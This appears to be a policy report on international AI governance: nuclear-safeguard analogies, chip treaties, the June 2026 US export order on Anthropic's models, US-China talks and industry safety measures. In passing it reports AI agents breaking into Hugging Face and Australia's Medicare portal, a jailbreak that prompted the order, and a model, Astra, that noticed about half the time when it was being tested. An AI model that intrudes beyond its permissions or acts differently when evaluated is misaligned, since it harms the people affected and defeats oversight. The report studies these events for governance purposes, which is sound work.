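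Fischer noticed that governments with advanced nuclear industries kept the agency at a distance when things were going well and gave it more power after something went wrong. They strengthened safeguards after the violations by Iraq and North Korea, and the agency's safety work after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The 2026 intrusions by AI models may create a similar opportunity, which governments will find easier to use if somebody has already drafted the rules and tested the methods.

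### Sharing safety technology with rivals

Inspectors can check a rival's promises, but they don't make its technology safer. *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024), examines when the United States helped the Soviet Union, Russia and China improve nuclear safety and security. According to Hatz's summary of the study, the outcome depended largely on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other.

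Rivals can share a simple device with little contact, as when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks on nuclear weapons. More complex systems require specialists to work together, often inside sensitive sites, where each side risks exposing its secrets. After the Cold War, American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together to improve how Russian sites guarded and accounted for nuclear material, helped by scientists who had begun to know and trust one another.

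Cooperation with China was more fragile. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls that China was a latecomer eager to learn when scientific contacts resumed in the 1970s. In the 1990s the two countries' laboratories began working together to protect nuclear material, but the programme collapsed at the end of the decade amid American allegations of Chinese espionage.

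Cooperation later resumed, and in 2016 the two governments opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Official engagement has since broken down again, according to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

Ding's explanation is persuasive, but a few cases aren't enough to separate the effect of trust from everything else that changed. Russia in the 1990s was short of money and accepted American funding, which may explain its openness as much as friendships between scientists do. China depended less on American help and was becoming a rival.

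RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) recommends caution about technical cooperation on AI. It considers risk-management protocols and incident reporting safer subjects because they are less likely to improve Chinese models. Bucknall and colleagues broadly agree about protocols. But Ding's cases suggest that governments should put experts in contact before the need arises. A new method for controlling a very capable model would probably fall at the complex end of the scale, and engineers who had never met would struggle to share it in a crisis.

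### Differences between AI and nuclear material

Most of the works in Hatz's review that consider the IAEA as a model for AI stress its limitations and how much the two technologies differ. Nuclear accounting works because plutonium is physical, so if a thief takes 5 kg, the plant has 5 kg less. Copying an AI model's weights leaves the original unchanged, so no equivalent of the material balance could detect the theft.

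Defenders of the comparison reply that governments can count chips instead. Belfield (2024), for example, points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each dual-use item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The most advanced AI chips also make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Baker (2023), cited by Hatz, similarly argues that governments could make AI about as easy to verify as nuclear weapons if they focused on hardware and prepared the methods early.

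Counting chips would help to find large training runs, but it would do much less about models that already exist, because a published model can spread without more chips being shipped. The comparison with nuclear safeguards therefore works better for limiting training than for controlling models after release. Sastry and colleagues add that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they emit no radiation.

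Private companies raise a different problem. Governments built the first nuclear programmes, but companies own most AI computing power and would fear that inspections could expose their trade secrets. Belfield recalls that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for that reason. Belfield replies that only five to ten very large companies matter for frontier training, and that inspectors could check a few randomly chosen chips for tampering. These checks would keep inspectors away from the models themselves, but inspectors would also learn little about what the models could do.

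### An AI agency and a chip treaty

Belfield proposes two institutions based on this comparison. An International AI Agency would set standards for frontier AI, monitor whether developers met them, and help spread the benefits. It would grow out of the network of national AI safety institutes, first comparing test results and later auditing data centres. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell advanced chips in large quantities only to countries that met the agency's standards. This follows Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars members from exporting nuclear material to non-nuclear states except under safeguards.

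Belfield answers three criticisms of the IAEA as a model. The first is that governments disagree about the dangers of AI, and Belfield replies that testing will produce the missing evidence. The second is that AI is intangible, and Belfield replies that training requires enormous data centres and large amounts of power. The third is that the IAEA has failed, and Belfield cites assessments that it has done well at agreeing safeguards and detecting violations. This last reply is fair about detection, but Iran and North Korea show how little detection may achieve without enforcement.

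Two of Belfield's assumptions look weaker now. One is that smuggling of advanced chips was insignificant, but Epoch AI's later estimates suggest that it was substantial. The other is that frontier performance will keep depending mainly on computing power, and Belfield admits that the proposal would make much less sense if it didn't. Chinese developers have partly made up for having fewer chips through distillation.

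Non-nuclear states have long objected that the five permanent members of the Security Council keep weapons that everyone else must renounce. Belfield expects similar complaints about the chip agreement, perhaps from large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. One answer is to let any country qualify by meeting the same published standards, which would also apply to the United States. Under the nuclear treaty, by contrast, only states that had tested a weapon before 1967 could count as nuclear powers.

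China's likely absence is a more serious difficulty. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, because of mistrust, Chinese objections to export controls and fears of espionage. Such a group could harmonise its members' tests, but could not verify limits on Chinese developers, the world's second-strongest. It would resemble CoCom, the Western committee that restricted exports to communist countries during the Cold War. Belfield argues that the agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips, which the existing controls did not.

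Even full Chinese membership would go beyond the nuclear precedent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Nuclear Suppliers Group both let the superpowers keep their own arsenals. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the superpowers agreed to the treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other and both saw an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Safeguards are therefore good evidence that rivals can work together to stop others from acquiring a dangerous technology, but much weaker evidence that they would limit their own.

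Time may also be short. The IAEA took about thirteen years to agree on its model for comprehensive inspections and more than another twenty to adopt the Additional Protocol. Belfield expects an AI agency to take years or decades too, and argues that it can grow in small steps. AI computing capacity is growing so quickly that inspectors who updated their methods at the IAEA's pace would be using ones designed for a much smaller industry.

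## Whether the United States and China would lead, alone or together

The United States and China have the capacity to support almost any shared safety measure. The remaining tests are whether they are willing to lead, whether they are credible, and whether others would follow. Speeches are weak evidence, because both governments now say they want AI to be safe. Their actions when safety requires sacrifices are better evidence, and the clearest American example is the June order that kept foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for up to eighteen days.

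### The June export order

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model was a version of the more powerful Mythos 5, with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from using its hacking abilities. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. As Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, the letter barred every foreign national from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

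The government was reacting to a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites press reports that the head of Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, told the government about it. Officials and Anthropic then had tense calls. A senior official later called the order "a last resort" after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the jailbreak unlocked Mythos's abilities in only one case. It also believed the same method would work on rival models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had not restricted.

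The order's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the department wrote to one company instead of publishing a rule for all companies. One provision the department relied on covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, and the law firm knew of no precedent for applying it to every foreigner in the world. The department had also concluded in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

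The government withdrew the order in two steps. On 26 June it exempted a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5, but not those on Fable 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models (Ghaffary and Eastland, 2026, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on standards for future ones. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. In mid-July, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) still described Mythos 5 as restricted to approved American users, so access to the stronger model may have taken longer to return.

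### How allies reacted

G7 leaders met in France a few days after the order. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused. President Macron said that France would not buy models from American companies if somebody could "just flip the switch" overnight. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for broad access to American models.

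The treatment of Britain is the most telling because its AI Security Institute is the best-funded public tester of AI, and few partners could be more useful to Washington in safety work. Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, said that British researchers had been studying the model when it became unavailable. If any of them were testing its safety, the order stopped them from examining the risk it was meant to reduce.

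European politicians called the order proof that their countries needed AI of their own, but many of them already thought so. The European Commission had proposed a package of measures for technological independence earlier in June, and Canada had just published a strategy with similar aims. Macron had also only threatened to stop buying, not decided to. But Bracy cites a report in *Wired* that dozens of European governments, companies and other organisations were leaving large American technology firms, or planning to, because they feared being cut off. They were changing their behaviour to depend less on American firms rather than following the United States' lead.

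### A fast regulator or an unreliable supplier

Someone worried about dangerous AI could find the order reassuring. The US government did what no other government could have done. After hearing about a weakness in a very capable model, it had the model taken offline worldwide within hours of sending a letter. It was willing to hurt Anthropic, one of the most valuable American companies, which had just filed to go public. It restored access after obtaining security commitments. It also influenced OpenAI, which agreed to release its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, first to a small group of partners that the administration had approved.

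The same events look worse to anyone who has to plan around American decisions. The government published no standard for when it would block a model, so neither developers nor allies could predict the next order. It treated Britain the same way as Russia. Some observers also took the order as further punishment of Anthropic. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the administration, pointed out that the government was banning the British from using American models while favouring chip exports to China.

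Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts initially signed an open letter against the order, and more than 170 had signed by the time DW reported on it. They argued that the order took good tools away from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a process set out in law, with clear and technically grounded rules.

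For international cooperation, the unfavourable reading is more convincing. The order showed that the United States can stop a model, which was never much in doubt, and that it will sometimes accept a commercial cost to do so. Other countries had no say in the order and received no information from it, so it was not a shared safety measure. An ally deciding whether to rely on American testing or incident reports needs to know what Washington will do next year, and the order made that harder to predict. Some of the damage is repairable. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish the technical features that make a model a concern, so that every developer would know what the limit is.

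American policy on international rules has been just as hard to predict. In September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and two days later he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an incident-warning system to China that same week. By 20 November Trump was announcing "joint guardrails" with Xi Jinping. The United States may have become more willing to cooperate, or the president and the Treasury may want different things. A partner would need to see the policy last longer before depending on it.

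### A frontier project shared with allies

Giving allies a share in the models could make American leadership more dependable. Belfield, who proposed the AI agency and chip agreement discussed earlier, also proposed a public-private partnership in which the United States, its allies and the leading companies would train frontier models together.

Belfield estimated in 2024 that if trends continued, a single training run in 2030 could need the equivalent of tens of millions of H100 chips and five gigawatts of power, after hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Only a few companies or states could pay for that. Since there would be few projects anyway, Belfield would rather have one that several democracies supervise than a handful that answer to shareholders or to one government. The joint project could train models at a few heavily guarded sites. In 2024, no AI company met the third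 of RAND's five security levels, which is roughly what it takes to keep out criminal gangs. Allies would join to get access to chips and to the resulting models. The partners would begin with a pilot project, increase spending if it worked, absorb the remaining frontier projects and finally negotiate with adversaries.

The June order now raises the obvious objection that an ally that helped pay for the project could still suddenly lose access to the models unless it had a legal right to them or held copies on its own territory. Current American policy is moving away from such guarantees. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump wants to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad.

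Money is a weaker incentive than Belfield expected. American technology companies already invest so much in data centres that they don't need allied governments to finance their training runs. Washington would have to compel them to merge their projects, and it has shown no sign of wanting to. The project would also make China suspicious because, like the Baruch Plan, it would secure one side's lead before reaching an agreement with the rival.

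A less demanding version would share rules instead of models. MacCarthy and Schonander mention that the G7 meeting discussed an American-led coalition to shape AI rules. The United States already leads Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperates on technology and supply chains and includes India. It could add joint testing with little extra effort if it guaranteed that members would keep access to the models they were testing.

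### What China offers

China presents itself as the more cooperative power. Its foreign ministry says that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, and calls the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China risks little by supporting the UN, because it has a veto in the Security Council and has not said which powers over its own developers it would give to a UN body.

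The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is a larger commitment. China launched it in Shanghai in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. India has not joined. According to Roytburg, the organisation appeals to developing countries by promising to share AI so that a few American companies do not dominate it. China has attracted members, but the organisation is too new to show whether it will change what they do. They also joined to obtain technology. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council in September that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. Pakistan was referring to American export controls, but a government with that view might also resist if China asked it to accept limits.

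China's strongest appeal to other countries is probably its open-weight models. Almost all the leading Chinese models are open, and MacCarthy and Schonander see this as a way to embed them in technical systems at home and abroad. A government that has downloaded one can keep using it whatever Beijing decides, which became more attractive after the June order. The experience of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform that OpenAI's agents broke into in July, also illustrates the appeal of open models. Its chief executive told the Security Council that the safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team when it tried to use them for defence, so the team turned to an open Chinese model.

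Giving models away is generous but does little for safety, because once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot withdraw it, fix it or stop users from removing its safeguards. Most of these users are also customers rather than followers, in Fang and Zhang's terms, since running a Chinese model does not commit them to following Chinese rules. The United States cannot easily object to China's open models, because its 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged open models for their "geostrategic value".

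### China's rules and motives

China regulates AI at home more directly than the United States does. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer generative AI to the public in ways that could influence opinion. These rules mainly cover content and barely address a model that escapes from a test. Belfield noted in 2024 that a draft Chinese AI law would give extra scrutiny to models trained with large amounts of computing power, and that the Communist Party had committed to creating a safety institute.

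In July Xi devoted one of the four parts of a major speech to AI safety and called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, sees the speech as a sign that the two governments are converging. Xiao is deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, but criticises the Chinese government for not publicly setting out an agenda for the talks, which leaves the United States to propose most of the topics. Xiao also says that both governments still have to build much of the capacity they need, because most experts on frontier AI work in companies and universities while officials make the decisions.

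Outsiders doubt China's motives as well as its openness. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an Indian commentary, argues that Beijing is happy to sound responsible while giving up none of its capability. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests at the September summit, so China may be using safety partly to improve its position in negotiations over chips. It could easily be worried about AI as well. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that Xi's remarks reflected growing worry inside China about whether any government can contain the technology (*Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI*, Los Angeles Times (2026)).

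Chinese commentators are equally suspicious of the Americans. Asia Times (2026) reported that state media and analysts argued Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the economist Cui Fan said the United States wanted to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological lead, which is close to what Bessent says openly.

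China has so far been more consistent than the United States and less transparent. Its officials have repeated the same position all year, which makes it slightly more credible. But China has not yet faced a public test comparable to the June order, where it would have to choose between safety and the interests of a leading Chinese developer. Until it does, its willingness to lead is hard to judge.

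### The September dialogue

The two governments had last held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Those talks went badly, partly because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the delegations differed because China treated the talks as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, while the United States saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

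When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to try government talks on AI again (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first round in New York in September. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of serious AI incidents. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the talks left out chip controls, and China had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

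Xi then visited Washington. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises the fact sheet that the White House published late on 25 September. The fact sheet announced a communication channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next meeting by November. China said in its own account that the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026). The summit produced no formal agreement on AI.

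### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent raised expectations in a New York speech before the leaders met again in November. He said the United States hoped to build the warning channel with China and exchange methods for testing large models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a Chinese-language report. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through foreign data centres, and the rule took effect on the day the presidents met. Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue.

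Trump and Xi talked in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump told reporters the next day that they would set up joint guardrails, but he did not say what these would be or when officials would negotiate them.

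Bessent said on television that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement from the talks included this. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* says China's foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems. Neither government has explained what would count as human involvement, which could mean that a commander must approve every strike or only the operation as a whole.

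On the same day, the United States, China and Russia issued a written joint declaration on reducing nuclear risks, but the public record contains less about AI.

| Commitment | Where it appears | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on risks and benefits | Written American and Chinese statements, September | A shared agenda |
| Channel for AI incidents | White House fact sheet, September | Staff, threshold and duties after a warning |
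| AI stays under human control | Chinese accounts, September and November | Any definition |
| Joint guardrails | Trump's remarks, 20 November | Content and timetable |
| Humans take part in military decisions | Bessent's interview, 20 November | Written text, scope and checks |

Officials had arranged another round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's 聯合新聞網. Neither government appears to have published results by early December.

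### When to send a warning

The incident channel is the most useful item in the table, but nobody has said when either side must use it. The Tribune compares it with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. That hotline worked because both governments knew what a nuclear incident was, but no similar definition exists for an AI incident.

Experts interviewed by VOA suggested different thresholds for a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected one whenever an AI agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the governments would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and said anything involving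 nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

If the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal had entered a similar Chinese one, Triolo's threshold would have required the United States to warn China, but Chan's probably wouldn't have, because the data were not very sensitive and nobody was hurt. Without a warning, China might have found the intrusion itself, traced it to an American company and mistaken it for espionage. A low threshold reduces that danger, but every warning also gives a rival information about an American model and its weaknesses. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect such information.

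A threshold alone would not be enough. Washington can't warn Beijing about an incident it hasn't heard of, and the Medicare case showed how slowly a company may report one. Triolo therefore argues that each government must first require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents. The American federal scheme for frontier models is voluntary. The two governments also have to find people to receive a warning and decide what to do with it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on either point two days before the Shenzhen meeting.

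Xiao suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, who could later become part of a more formal arrangement. This would require almost no resources and would let the two sides practise on minor incidents before a serious one. They might also find it easier to agree on a threshold after discussing a few real cases.

### How much the dialogue should attempt

American experts disagree about what the talks should achieve. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, wants them to aim for agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too ambitious. They would have technical experts exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, without either side making its actions conditional on the other's. They want to follow the example of the 2024 statement by Presidents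 Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had to trust the other, because each already thought this sensible.

Parallel action of this kind is realistic for testing methods and reporting, where a country gains from good practice even if its rival has none. It is of little use for restraint that requires sacrifice. A government that does only what it would have done anyway takes on no extra share of the burden, so the arrangement has no leader in the sense used here. Parallel action also could not support a limit on training, where each side's restraint depends on the other's.

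McGuire suspects that the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. The United States is ahead, and China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept a limit now.

### A halt led by both powers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of very capable AI, proposes a far more demanding arrangement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every mental task), possibly for decades. They believe developers do not know how to make such a system share human aims, and that it could well cause human extinction.

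They want the United States and China to lead together because a halt by only one would achieve little. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. The two governments would therefore form an Executive Council, which could admit other powerful states later, and use their influence to bring in the rest of the world.

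The draft would control training, chips and research.

1. Training: it would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be free. The ban starts at a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and below the estimated size of some open models released in 2025.
2. Chips: members would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.
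3. Research: governments would prohibit work that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. They would check through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

The ban on research is the most controversial part, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike it themselves. They defend it by estimating that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, too few for the draft's monitoring to cover. Limits on chips would therefore gradually stop working unless research slowed as well.

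Members would enforce the agreement first with export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, they could take further action to disrupt a dangerous project. The United States and China would each keep their own means of checking compliance, so neither would have to trust the other or an international agency.

In one respect this agreement would be fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the two leading countries would give up the most, and the United States would give up its lead. Scher and colleagues list other drawbacks, including lost benefits from better AI, leaks of sensitive information and powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They think even a 10% chance of extinction justifies accepting all of these drawbacks. Readers who think extinction is far less likely, or who expect safety research to keep pace with AI development, will find the drawbacks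 much too great.

The proposal describes what joint leadership would require better than it explains why either government would accept it. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist. They suggest reaching the full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. The September channel could count as a very small first step. They also warn that waiting makes the task harder. If developers train a dangerous model before the halt, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would require much more intrusive checks.

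### The states left out

Leadership by the two powers alarms many other countries. The Tribune complains that Washington and Beijing have built a private channel that does nothing for the remaining 191 members of the United Nations. It warns that their talks about avoiding a crisis could turn into talks about rules for everybody, and that the two governments could define incidents and dangerous capabilities before anyone else sees a draft. Neither power signed the leaders' call for common standards and verification when it was launched that September.

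The objection is weaker against the incident channel than against the institute's treaty. Other countries lose nothing if the United States and China warn each other about accidents, and they benefit if the warnings keep a misunderstanding from becoming a conflict. They would still need warnings of their own, as Australia did. But under the draft treaty, a council of two could decide whether a university in Brazil or a company in France may keep more than 16 advanced chips in its own building. Scher and colleagues defend the small council because fewer members can change the rules faster. They expect other states to join once those states understand the danger. They also offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, though after June a government might reasonably ask who could cut off that access.

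The Tribune also sees an advantage in the rivalry. Because the two powers compete for customers, they may struggle to impose terms on everyone else, and a large market such as India can bargain with both. The Tribune urges India to use that position to influence the definitions while the two governments still disagree about them.

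## What AI and chip firms can underwrite

Private companies hold much of what the two governments would need to keep their promises, such as incident logs and records of who uses which chips. The largest companies could also easily pay for shared measures that governments have neglected. But a company that funds joint testing this year can stop next year, so its funding doesn't guarantee that the testing will continue. Some measures also need powers that no company has.

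| What a measure needs | Can firms provide it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Model access, incident logs, secure weights, research on unreleased systems | Only firms can | They own the models and the records |
| Standards, research grants, common cyber defences | They can fund these but not guarantee them | Any firm can leave, and competitors need not join |
| Legal force, inspection of rivals, legitimacy | No | These require public authority or the consent of those affected |

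### Access to unreleased models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a developer much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. They would check safety practices, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. They would get desks, badges, laptops and roughly the same permissions as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. By November, evaluators had started work at Anthropic, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

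This goes further than the access government institutes usually get, which is to a nearly finished model shortly before release. Several of the 2026 intrusions happened during internal tests or research, and an examiner who arrives just before release would see little of that work.

The evaluators' independence is harder to establish. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion piece, says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. That would average $200 million a year, about two and a half times the annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, so money is clearly no obstacle, but Accenture would be judging its own client. The article also objects to METR, which investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, because one of METR's funders was co-founded by a man who now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's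 president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

Evaluators can't stop a release, either. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI found its Astra model was extremely good at hacking and paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security. The pause was expensive and is good evidence that OpenAI was willing to slow down. But Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and OpenAI released it even though the testers said they could not determine whether it was safe. Axios's *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei has called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, which developers cannot grant it themselves.

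### What firms fund together

The Frontier Model Forum is the industry's main safety body. Its six members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats such as attempted theft, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says recipients may use the information only for safety and security. A company that discovers a jailbreak can therefore warn competitors whose models may have the same flaw. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved their security as a result, though it gives no figures.

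The Forum distinguishes this exchange from incident reporting, in which a company notifies a public authority after a defined event, usually because the law requires it. It warns that companies will share less if sharing triggers a legal duty to report. That is probably true, but keeping the two separate means the exchange would not have helped Australia after the Medicare breach. The exchange also leaves out Chinese developers and Elon Musk's xAI, although the Forum plans to try sharing with developers outside its membership.

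The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts the fund's total at just over $10 million since October 2023, a modest sum that came from four of the companies and several philanthropic donors. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the latest round gave over $5 million to 11 projects, chosen from more than 100 proposals, and that the fund will spend what remains on narrowly defined research. By comparison, Britain's Alignment Project awarded £27 million to 60 projects in its first round, as Cummings reported in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (2026). OpenAI alone committed $7.5 million to the project, and Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic also contributed. Companies seem willing to give more when a government runs the scheme, and the scheme is then less likely to collapse if one of them loses interest.

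Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a better example of a firm supplying a common defence. In April 2026 the company withheld its strongest model, Mythos Preview, from general release because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic gave up general sales of the model for a time. Repairs to widely used software also protect people outside the project, so part of the benefit is a public good. Epoch AI's review in June found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear, so defenders may have gained less than the restriction suggests.

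Anthropic alone chose who could take part. When Washington restricted the later Mythos 5 in June, even trusted partners had to wait two weeks for an exemption. A foreign hospital or bank could benefit from such a project but could not safely rely on it.

### Cloud providers and chipmakers

Companies that rent out computing power know how many chips each customer uses and for how long, which is enough for a rough check on training. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, 50,000 of these chips would reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, in about 58 days. The provider could report a rental of that size without looking at the model.

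But the record shows only what the customer could have done. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. It compares this with the test ban treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. To tell training from ordinary use, an inspector would need more detailed records from the provider or the developer. A developer could also divide its work among several providers, so somebody would have to combine their records. Google would be reporting on itself, because it trains models in its own data centres.

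Besides TSMC's production records, inspectors could use Nvidia's sales records, which would show who first bought the chips, though not where smuggled ones went. New chips could contain features that confirm their location or record how their owners use them. China would have to trust those features, but in July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Chipmakers also have a reason to resist a cap on training, since it would probably reduce their sales.

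### The coordination gap

Companies have less reason to prepare for a shared emergency than to secure their own products. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) finds that the safety policies developers publish mostly concern prevention, such as adding safeguards or withholding a model once it reaches a dangerous level of ability. Mengesha argues that even prevention that is 99% reliable will sometimes fail. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would then be discussing how to respond for the first time, in the middle of a crisis.

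The argument resembles Kindleberger's account of free-riding. Preparation benefits everybody, but the company that keeps staff on standby or slows a release bears the costs. A company that announces exactly when it would act also loses room to bargain with regulators and competitors. If it sets the trigger too low, false alarms create pressure to relax it, and if too high, harm builds up unnoticed. Uncertainty makes the problem worse. Mengesha cites climate change experiments in which players had to contribute enough collectively to avoid a catastrophe. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even though they wanted it to succeed.

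Mengesha's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, kept by a public authority. An independent panel would write the scenarios. Each company and agency would then file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it would commit. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans and organise exercises. Companies with good plans could get access to public computing power or government contracts. Companies might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act.

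The Medicare case shows how this could help. OpenAI could have filed a plan to notify an affected government within a day, and Australia could have named the office to receive the notice. An exercise could then have revealed that OpenAI planned to send it to an inbox for tip-offs from the public.

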